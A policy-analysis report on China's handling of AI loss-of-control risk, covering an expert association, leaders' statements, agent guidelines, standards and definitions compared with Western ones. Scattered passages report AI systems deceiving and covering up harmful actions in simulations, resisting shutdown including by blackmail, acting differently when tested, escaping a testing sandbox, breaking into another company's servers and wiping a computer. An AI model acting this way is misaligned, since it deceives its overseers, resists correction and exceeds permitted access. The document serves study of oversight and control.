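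Foreigners could learn a good deal from knowing which agency is the patron, because the planning agency is mainly interested in economic growth, whereas the CAC already has powers over AI services that it could use to make companies act. "Support" may also mean anything from money and instructions to not objecting. In October 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers by the same three researchers as the Carnegie paper, still described the relationship as ambiguous.

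### What its best-known experts fear

Singer and colleagues single out Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable in building the association. Fu announced it to the world, but she does not appear on its website. All four take loss of control seriously, but they worry about different parts of the problem.

**Andrew Yao** is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and the most alarmed of the four about the technology itself. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the machines or from malicious people. In June 2025 he added a mechanism, that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American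 research institute that warns of extinction from AI, quotes the remark. (The memo dates the association's founding to June 2025, four months too late.)

By July 2026 Yao was using more technical language. He listed three categories of frontier risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The published account does not define the second. In AI research, "long-horizon" usually describes tasks with many steps, so Yao may have been thinking of agents that go off course during long tasks. That reading would be closer to TC260's 2026 clauses on agents than to his earlier warning about a new species.

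**Zeng Yi** is more concerned with a superintelligent system's goals. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that people had not yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a 2024 interview he compared how such a system might see people to how people see ants. On this view, an AI system could be dangerous without being hostile, because human interests would count for little in its decisions. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

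Fu Ying connects control with rivalry between states. In Paris, she recalled discussing the future dangers of AI with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in 2019. According to the English version of her remarks, she told them that if China and the United States worked together with other countries, "we'll find a way to keep AI under control", but that if the two used advanced AI against each other, the machines were more likely to win.

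Fu is less confident in the Chinese version, where she says only that humans "should have the possibility" (应该有可能) of controlling machines. Her reasoning is the same in both languages. It is also a diplomat's argument, because it makes American restrictions on Chinese technology look like a danger to everyone. It could still be right, since two countries in a race have less time for testing and neither wants to be the first to switch a system off.

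**Xue Lan** has said less about how control might fail, but he has contributed by writing the demand for human control into documents. He chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms and co-wrote the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues. He also led the drafting of a Chinese report that treats AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it but none will supply enough of it alone. On the panel with Sanders, he complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented.

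These people are serious and have access to officials, but their opinions are not necessarily the association's. Its texts have to be acceptable to all eight institutions in the network, including CCID and a think tank that answers to the industry ministry.

### What the association itself has written

The texts closest to an official position are the document the association presented in Paris, the description on its website, and the material from its events in Shanghai.

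| Text | Loss of control | Catastrophic risk | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch document, February 2025 | Not named | Named, together with existential risk | "Safe, controllable, and reliable" AI; a way to curb dangerous models |
| Website's description of the association's purpose | Not named | Not named | AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity" |
| Company commitments released at its July 2025 session | Not named | Not named | Risks in "frontier fields", without a definition |
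| Account of its July 2026 dialogue | Named in Yao's remarks only | Not named | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" AI |

The launch document, by far the most substantial, is a six-point "initiative" that Singer and colleagues published in English and Chinese. The association wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, with safety institutes sharing what they learn about common risks. It also proposes cooperation against misuse by terrorists and organised crime, shared safety standards, joint technical research, and help for developing countries. Much of this could appear in any Chinese diplomatic text on AI.

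In its third point, by contrast, the association calls for scientists and governments to agree on risks and "red lines", and for warnings about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to humans. TC260 did not add human survival to its principles until seven months later. France and India had announced counterparts to the safety institutes only weeks before the association's call, and Singer and colleagues note that neither mentioned the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

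Catastrophic risk is broader than loss of control because it also includes people misusing AI systems that work as instructed. The drafters surely counted loss of control among the existential risks they had in mind, but they did not say so explicitly.

As with TC260's first framework, the English is firmer than the Chinese. In English, the association wants to "set early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems. The Chinese has only 进行预警 ("give early warning") and doesn't mention thresholds, so the thresholds that some foreign researchers welcomed may have been added in translation. Without a threshold fixed in advance, a warning can depend simply on someone's judgement that things look bad.

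In the first point, though, the Chinese wording is more specific. In the English version, the international community should be "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". In the Chinese, it should have the means (手段) to curb their distribution (分发) and operation. "Distribution" would naturally include putting a model's files online for anyone to download.

This passage comes closest to the second half of *shikong*, people's ability to oversee and stop a system. It is also in some tension with Fu's remarks in Paris that same week. She defended open-source AI on the grounds that openness helps people find and fix flaws, while Yoshua Bengio, a fellow panelist, worried about criminals using it. The document does not explain how China, whose companies release many of the leading open models, would curb one that proved dangerous after release.

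The association's website adds very little information. When DigiChina found it in February 2025, it had many dead links and no Chinese version, so it was clearly not written for Chinese developers. DigiChina quoted the site's statement that the association represents China in dialogue with institutions around the world.

### A plenary, a set of commitments and an evening dialogue

The association's first major public activity after Paris was organising the three-hour plenary on development and safety at the 2025 World AI Conference. No main session at the conference had focused on AI safety before. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue took part, as did Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI considers Yu's warning significant because CAICT advises the government and helps write standards.

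Yu spoke about misuse. Of the Chinese warnings about control that Concordia AI reports from the main sessions, Zheng Nanning's was the clearest. Zheng, a scientist who had briefed the Party's Politburo that April, said that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways that humans could neither predict nor control. He was speaking at the conference's main forum, not at the association's plenary.

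The plenary's most concrete result was an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. CAICT and an industry alliance had published the first version in December 2024, with 17 signatories. The new version widened the sixth commitment from research on frontier safety to preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. It also dropped the earlier mention of AI agents and robots. This was a step backwards on loss of control, because agents were about to become TC260's main concern. A seventh commitment, to take part in international dialogue on safety, suits the association's purpose but requires little engineering work from companies.

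Accounts of who signed appear to conflict. Concordia AI found that the commitments' website listed the original 17 companies and five new ones, including the phone maker Honor and the telecommunications company ZTE. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, one of the original 17, was absent from the second round. Both may be right if the website still lists the original companies whether or not they signed the new text. DeepSeek's absence would matter more than the addition of Honor because DeepSeek builds some of China's most capable models.

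The association held another, smaller event in Shanghai a year later, on 18 July 2026. It was a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2026). The guests included delegation members from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from embassies.

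At this event, Yao spoke about long-horizon loss of control and presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory described a way to grade the maturity of an organisation's safety practices. The programme was much more technical than the general speeches in Paris. The agenda included the role of AI safety research institutions, a question the association had evidently not settled for itself after 17 months.

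### No tests of its own

Singer and colleagues found no sign in 2025 that the association tested AI models. They could identify no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The same team repeated the finding in AI Frontiers that October, so the article isn't independent confirmation, but Geopolitechs had also described a testing role as unlikely in the short term. The tests presented at the 2026 dialogue don't contradict these assessments, because they belonged to Tsinghua and other members rather than to the association itself.

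Some of those members do work directly relevant to loss of control. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing severe risks. An accompanying report assessed 18 leading models against it. The dangers covered include self-replication, strategic deception, AI research without human control, and collusion between systems. This work is far more specific than anything the association has issued.

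A March 2025 study addressed Yao's worry about deception even more directly. Its contributors included Xu Wei, the deputy director of Yao's institute at Tsinghua, and researchers from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. They tested 12 language models in 14,400 simulations of high-stakes decisions, such as those in a war or a pandemic. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), many models chose harmful actions on their own and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better were often riskier. The simulations can't show how often this would happen in real use, but they mean that a member of the association was producing evidence of such behaviour more than a year before TC260 cited any.

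The association's members lack authority. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) describes the Shanghai laboratory as perhaps China's most capable tester of frontier models, but finds little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release or that its results affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

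If a Chinese company saw one of its models copy itself to outside servers, the association could not order the company to hand over the model, and on the public evidence neither could any of its member laboratories. The association might still be a useful contact for a foreign institute that wanted to warn China or ask what had happened. It would at least be a better place to start than the public email address that OpenAI used in Australia. It is unclear how quickly a call to Tsinghua would reach someone able to act, and nothing public suggests that anyone has tried.

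### Displaced by a new organisation?

The association was still active in the second half of 2026. According to the account of the July dialogue, it promised to continue research on frontier safety testing, promote standards and represent China in exchanges with foreign institutes. There seems to be no public record of the association holding a later event, so the evidence for its status at the end of the year is that promise and an event more than four months old.

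Two days before the dialogue, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led organisation of states headquartered in Shanghai. It has much stronger political backing than China's network of professors, and Xi himself presented it to the conference. This might suggest that China had lost interest in the network.

The two have different jobs, however. Graylin describes the new organisation as a project to build AI infrastructure and skills for developing countries. Its founders include no major Western democracy, whereas most members of the first network of safety institutes are Western countries or their allies. Without Britain, the United States or Japan, the new organisation cannot replace the association as a channel for talking to those countries' institutes. The two overlap somewhat in helping poorer countries with AI, which was the sixth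 point of the Paris document, and the association may well lose that part of its work.

The association is more likely to lose attention than to be formally replaced. In 2025 it had a main session at the conference, and in 2026 its reported event was a closed evening meeting. The association may have dropped in rank, or the meeting may have been closed because frank technical discussion works better without an audience.

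Triolo sees the association as part of a growing group of Chinese safety bodies, in which those in Shanghai build the tools for testing models and those in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. His description matches what the members do, but it also implies that the association matters less, because foreign experts can go straight to the laboratory or university that has the results.

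Its influence at home looks weaker still. In 2026, Graylin's contacts close to the regulators mostly understood "safety" as security and control of information. He found that Chinese AI companies largely did not treat loss of control as a priority, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Yao and his colleagues have convinced one another and many foreigners that the danger is real, but the companies that build the models are harder to convince, and the association has no power over them.

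## What Chinese leaders say about human control and what developers must do

Unlike the association, the Party leadership and the ministries can compel Chinese companies to act. Since 2024 China's leaders have repeatedly called for AI that is safe and controllable, usually without saying who might lose control of what. Ministries have begun to turn parts of TC260's framework into standards and guidelines. The existing binding rules for companies mostly concern content, labelling and the treatment of users.

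Some of the leaders' statements come much closer than others to the idea of runaway AI:

| Date | Setting | Main point | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Decision of the Party's Third Plenum | A system for supervising AI safety | Public safety in general |
| February 2025 | Politburo session on a safer China | Prevention of AI risks in advance | Public safety in general |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" AI | Technical and political control |
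| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | AI always under human control | People's control of AI, mixed with relations between states |
| September 2026 | Essay by the minister of state security | Threats to the political system and to infrastructure | State control and national security |
| November 2026 | Party journal *Qiushi* | An "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival | AI escaping control |

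### AI next to food safety and disaster prevention

In the decision from its Third Plenum, a full meeting of its members, the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, interviewed an observer who pointed out that the phrase is in a section on public security and public safety. The observer called it the first direct reference to AI safety, as distinct from content safety, in such a high-level document, and thought the leadership no longer saw AI mainly as a public opinion problem that it could leave to the CAC.

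The placement makes it unlikely that the committee meant only chatbot censorship. But the phrase does not mention AI escaping control, and the interviewee thought the system's form was open to debate. The creation of the association did not settle that question. AI Frontiers describes the association as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

On 28 February 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on building a safer China. According to Concordia AI, the officials classed AI under public security, together with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and favoured "preemptive prevention" for all of these. Prevention matters even more for runaway AI than for bad food, because inspectors can remove bad food from sale. But the other items on the list are familiar hazards, so the officials probably had all kinds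 of accidents and misuse in mind, not only runaway AI.

At a second session, in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke about AI itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) quotes him as calling for better laws and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. TC260 used almost the same list in its 2026 principle on preventing loss of control. Xi's sentence is general enough to cover leaked data or political rumours, but TC260 evidently thought it also covered agents that stop behaving as intended.

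### What Xi means by human control

Xi demanded that AI always be under human control in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) places this demand in the second of his four points, on risk awareness. Xi also asked the authorities to watch AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, two of TC260's three classes of risk. The Straits Times interpreted the speech as a sign that concern about AI escaping control had reached China's highest-level political messaging.

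That is plausible, though the demand dates from the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and the rest of the speech makes the demand's meaning less clear. In the same point, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which concerns how states treat each other. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", which suggests coexistence more than a struggle for control.

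DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes "controllability" (可控) as a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, but warns that its meaning varies widely and can include political control and cybersecurity. The term can also mean independence from foreign suppliers. For example, Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* uses "indigenous controllability" for the government's wish to run agents on domestic operating systems and open-source chips.

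Xi's sentence in Shanghai, read plainly, is about people and machines, and he repeated it in Washington that September. It comes closer to addressing loss of control than the Third Plenum's phrase or the two Politburo sessions. But he did not describe how people might lose control, and an official who cared only about censorship or foreign chips could agree with him.

### The security minister and the Party journal

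China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in a journal affiliated with the CAC on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen named six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, Lee (2026) examines Chen Yixin's essay. Chen began with political security, writing that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He also warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His remedies included stronger Party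 leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology. He worried most that people using AI would cause the Party to lose control over society.

Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). This warning is much closer to TC260's runaway scenario. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

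The Party's main theoretical journal printed the idea that an AI system's own goals could endanger humanity, which Xi does not mention in any of his three statements in the table. However, some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the journal did not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", which does not necessarily mean AI that rapidly improves itself.

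### Labels before loss of control

TC260 began turning its first framework into standards in January 2025, when it published a draft map of 24 current and future standards. Concordia AI found that the map included plans for new standards on loss of control, alignment, agent safety and risk assessment. One proposed standard, the "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", was meant to address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

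The standards on labelling AI-generated content came first. They fit the CAC's long-standing interest in online content, and labelling requirements are much easier to specify than requirements for preventing loss of control. An inspector can see whether a video has a label. A standard for loss of control needs a test of whether a model would evade its operators, and nobody has a reliable one.

Even labelling has been hard to enforce. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, published in January 2026, found that short-video platforms still carried a lot of unlabelled AI content. Hidden labels often disappeared when users compressed or edited a file. A standard on runaway agents would face a harder problem, because the system might remove its own safeguards.

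The industry ministry's own standards committee published a draft plan in March 2025 that covered interpretability, risk classification and the safety of agents in use. The plan allowed two to three years to finish the work. If the committee keeps to that schedule, some of the relevant standards will not exist until 2027 or 2028.

In February 2025 the Chinese government replaced its 2005 national emergency plan and added AI safety to the risks that officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Concordia AI noted that detailed measures for frontier AI had yet to appear. TC260's framework doesn't define a reportable event, so it doesn't tell an AI company whether to report a model that copies itself.

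Some newer rules do create duties. In spring 2026 regulators issued trial measures on AI ethics. The earlier draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, told companies and universities that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or hire one. According to a note by the translators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the committees must confirm both that the technology does not endanger human lives and that it does not undermine the Party-led social order.

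The rules for AI companions are more exact. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a provider must assess safety and report to the provincial cyberspace administration before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. By contrast, TC260 has proposed thresholds for advanced AI since 2024 but has not given numbers, perhaps because dangerous abilities are harder to measure than user counts.

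### What the agent guidelines ask for

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued the most specific official text on controlling agents. It is called "implementation opinions", or "implementation guidelines" in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Much of it promotes agents. It lists 19 areas of use and supports a State Council plan for more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

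In its Q&A, the Cyberspace Administration of China also gives safety reasons, saying that agents' high autonomy and high-level permissions have led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控). Four months later, TC260 used a very similar phrase in its principle on control, so the guidelines may be influencing the framework as well as being influenced by it.

The agencies want tools that can discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. Suppose a hypothetical office agent starts deleting customer records while tidying a shared drive:

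- To **discover** the problem, monitoring software notices an unusual number of deletions.
- To **intervene**, the software pauses the agent and asks an employee what to do.
- To **block** it, the company withdraws the agent's permission to delete.
- To **recover**, the company restores the records from a backup.

The last step works for deleted files but not for a leaked secret or a payment that a thief has already spent. For actions like these, the company needs to block the agent before it acts.

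The Straits Times reports that the guidelines "require" developers to improve these abilities. The clause is weaker in Geopolitechs' translation, where a passage on the technical toolchain calls for developing such tools but doesn't assign the work to a particular company or set a standard the tools must meet.

In a separate clause, the agencies call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. For the office agent, these could be closing an account, emailing a customer and sorting incoming mail, respectively. Users should keep the right to know what the agent decides on its own and have the final say over those decisions. These boundaries are more practical than TC260's general demand for human decisions at critical stages, because a programmer can build them into the agent's permissions.

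The guidelines list "loss of operational control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system flaws. This is the ordinary engineering sense of *shikong*, and nothing in the clause suggests an agent with its own aims. Another clause calls for agent behaviour that complies with the law and "mainstream societal values". The same monitoring tools could therefore stop an agent both from deleting records and from repeating a banned political opinion.

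### Legal force and outside testing

The guidelines carry more weight than TC260's framework because three powerful agencies issued them, but they are not formally a departmental rule, and their security clauses set no fines. Companies in sensitive sectors may still face obligations, since the agencies plan to use filing, testing and product recalls in those sectors under existing laws and standards. The agencies also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would bind companies directly.

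For daily entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry discipline. This is reasonable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but an office agent can also be very capable and have access to a company's whole network. The agent that wiped a Tsinghua student's work computer would probably have been in this lighter tier, because the tiers depend on where people use an agent and how much effect it may have there, and the effect is hard to judge before something goes wrong.

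Under the guidelines, independent bodies would offer assessment as a service, testing agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance. They would recognise each other's results and help customers choose products. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and call for outside bodies and researchers to test and audit open models. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

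A company that commissions its own test can choose the tester and may be able to limit what the tester sees. This matters more when testing for deception than for speed or quality, because a tester may find signs of deception only with access to the model's training and internal records. In July 2026 Chinese authorities also started building a state-led safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of what the benchmark addresses, and it could address both without testing whether a model evades control.

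China still has no general AI law to settle these questions. In March 2025 the Standing Committee of the national legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research", and Concordia AI judged that a law was distant. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, and on related matters such as data, computing power and algorithms. In August 2026, seventeen months after the Standing Committee's promise, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation.

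### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies publish some safety information, but very little of it concerns loss of control. CAICT reports that in July 2025, 18 companies described how they were carrying out the AI Safety Commitments, in areas from risk management to frontier safety research.

DeepSeek's reported absence from the second round is poor evidence that the company was backing away from safety. A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers article argues that the second text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek was among those that reported on the first. This fits CAICT's description of the second text as a framework whose release it led.

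AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the international commitments made at the Seoul summit, which put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. Companies elsewhere also had a patchy record. Lee writes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests found anything alarming.

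CAICT's report is a good guide to Chinese industry's position. Eight months before TC260 described models that resist shutdown, CAICT cited tests in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 84% of cases to avoid being switched off. Every model it named in this passage was American. CAICT also wrote that large reasoning models of up to 671 billion parameters behave better when they recognise a test. DeepSeek's R1 is that size, so the finding probably includes a Chinese model that CAICT chose not to name.

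The report's examples of good practice are similarly uneven. CAICT cites Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to show how a company can set red lines, but it cites OpenAI for limits on frontier risks. The Chinese industry alliance's benchmark covers content, data and ethics, while the examples of tests for dangerous abilities come from American companies and the research group METR.

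Some companies also describe self-improving AI as a goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. TC260 had asked for vigilance about this trend two months earlier, though the remarks don't prove that the companies ignore the danger. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute.

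### How seriously does China take the risk?

Lee, one of the clearest sceptics, argues that the main tension in China is between control and speed, whereas Americans argue about safety and speed. By control she means the Party's command over information, data and social order. She says the Ministry of State Security and the CAC favour control, while the planning agency and the industry ministry favour speed, with a target of more than 90% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2030. Lee admits that the camps overlap. For example, the CAC issued the agent guidelines with both of the agencies that favour speed.

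Lee does find a Chinese community concerned with frontier risk, including the Shanghai laboratory with its "yellow lines" and "red lines", but thinks it has much less authority than the security and industrial agencies. Chinese companies worry more about breaking rules on political content, which could ruin their business now, than about a future catastrophe. She also sees little sign in published military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint, and she asks "whose control" Xi means when he calls for human control.

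China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also warned that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the West's. The sceptics' best evidence is what China enforces. Companies have firm duties on content, labels and companion apps, but mostly advice about agents that escape control.

The other side can point to how widely the idea has spread. Official concern about AI risk appeared at the Third Plenum, in the emergency plan and in the planned standards within about seven months, and Concordia AI saw steady movement towards concrete measures. After the first framework was published, a researcher at a government cybersecurity evaluation centre highlighted its provisions on loss of human control. Experts at a national laboratory in Beijing called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and cited Geoffrey Hinton. The *Qiushi* article is stronger evidence because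 it raised the issue of human survival with Party readers.

Lee's distinction is useful, but the Party may prefer to keep the two kinds of control together because, as Sheehan and Singer observed, runaway AI would escape the Party's control too. Chinese officials seem to take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but not yet seriously enough to slow development.

Many Chinese experts would say that slowing down is unnecessary. According to Geopolitechs, they think that American scenarios depend on agents with "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", and that people can instead limit a system's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a possible response in Beijing as pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

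The Chinese state can cut connections faster than most governments. But the argument depends on the limits holding, and they failed in the incidents that TC260 cites. An internet blackout would also do a lot of damage in China without reaching copies abroad.

Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, suggests a parallel with climate policy that could help settle the dispute. He argues that Chinese leaders came to believe in the danger of climate change and did not merely want energy security, citing China's efforts to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. He says AI safety likewise has to become China's own priority instead of a foreign demand.

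By that standard, the best evidence of seriousness would be a rule that required a sacrifice and that could not be explained by the Party's interest in content or domestic technology. An example would be a rule that kept a leading Chinese model off the market because the model had evaded its tests. There is no public sign of such a rule yet.

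## How Chinese wording and mandates compare with Western ones

A Chinese report of *shikong* and a Western report of "loss of control" may describe very different events. A glossary published at Tsinghua University in December 2025 defines *shikong* so broadly that many everyday software failures fit the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by experts from many countries, uses "loss of control" only for disasters that nobody has seen yet.

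It is just as easy to match Chinese institutions with the wrong Western ones. In China, laboratories, think tanks, a standards committee and the association divide work that Britain gives to a single government institute.

### A definition from Tsinghua

Li Qiang, director of the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the CISS glossary's entry on loss of control. Without an established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI to build on, Li starts from the general concept of control and treats any situation that falls short of it as loss of control.

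Li writes that controlling something requires people to assess it clearly and accurately and to adjust what it is doing, a definition that draws on a dictionary and a 2024 work on command and control technology. Nobody can yet give a clear and accurate account of what happens inside a large language model, so on a strict reading of this definition, people have never fully controlled one.

The definition Li finally proposes for AI is easier to apply. It joins the two halves of *shikong* with "or", so a system is out of control if it does not run as intended or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This makes the definition very wide. It covers a chatbot that invents a court case, even if its owner can switch it off in a second, because the chatbot is not running as intended. It also covers a trading program that does exactly what its owner wants but acts too fast for anyone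 to check.

Li sets no minimum for the harm, the duration or the system's abilities. Li also does not specify whose intentions matter, which is important when a user wants something the developer has forbidden. A diagram in the entry plots the level of control, from absolute control to loss of control, against risk, so Li evidently sees control as a matter of degree. A definition with levels would have suited that view better.

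The entry also includes two narrower senses from Chinese documents. A white paper on agents uses "behavioural" loss of control for cases where an agent leaves its set track because of mismatched goals, poor resource management or gradual drift, with unpredictable physical consequences. Taken literally, "physical" would exclude an agent that only deletes files, which was probably not the intent. The other sense, from Framework 2.0, is loss of control over weapons knowledge.

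### An analogy with armed groups

As a military lawyer, Li looks to international law for help. It has two tests of whether a state controls an armed group:

- **Overall control:** the state helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, besides giving it money, training or equipment.
- **Effective control:** there is proof that the state directly ordered the particular actions in question.

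Li suggests applying both tests by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI had something like overall control, because it had built the models and set them their task. But it lacked effective control over the break-in itself, because nobody told the models to enter another company's servers.

The analogy is useful for deciding who should be held responsible for what an agent does. A court would hold the developer responsible if it required proof of overall control, but might not if it required proof of direct orders. The analogy is much less useful for deciding whether anyone can stop the agent, because a state can order an attack and then be unable to call it off.

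The test of effective control is also too strict for AI agents. People use agents so that they don't have to order each step, so almost every agent would fail this test as soon as it started work. Li's definition of *shikong* uses "effective" in a more ordinary sense, to describe oversight that works.

A Western paper, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), makes direct orders even less central. It uses four types of control described by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. This is unsafe because people rarely say everything they mean, and sometimes impossible, as with the order "disobey me". Under delegated control, at the other extreme, the system does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting to be told.

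Uuk and colleagues focus on the types of control between these extremes, in which the system interprets an order with common sense or works out what the person wants. They define loss of control as a failure of these types of control that leaves developers unable to reliably predict or steer the system. Their definition resembles both halves of Li's, but it takes only the developer's point of view. This settles whose intentions count, but it ignores a user whose agent has gone wrong.

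### Narrow and wide definitions in the West

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes this from current cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. The report names three conditions for loss of control: the system can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so.

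The previous edition, from January 2025, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" instead. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that this left open whether a case where recovery is possible but very costly would count as loss of control. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer definition because it is narrow, arguing that catastrophes need a different kind of response from lesser failures. It also notes that "impossible" need not mean extinction, since people might survive but permanently have no say in their future.

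Stix and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. They divide the subject by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
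- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. The researchers took a 2011 US government threshold of $1 billion for a cyberattack on data to count as a national event and adjusted it for inflation.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) summarizes research that doesn't count deviations, which are small failures, as loss of control. The researchers drew 40 scenarios from 130 works, and 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded loss of control, four were strict, and none was small enough to be a deviation. This is weak support for excluding small failures, because people who write scenarios about AI disasters have little reason to describe something as minor as a deleted file. The researchers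 also used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief. The *Playbook* describes the categories as approximate.

Western lawmakers use much wider definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in a 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that act against their instructions, work outside their intended scope or subvert a shutdown mechanism. An agent that merely disobeyed its user could meet parts of that definition and would meet Li's.

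The Chinese term is broad and the international report's is narrow, but not all Western terms are narrow. How broad a definition is probably depends more on its purpose than on the country it comes from. Lawmakers want to catch problems early, while scientists estimating the likelihood of a disaster need to define it exactly.

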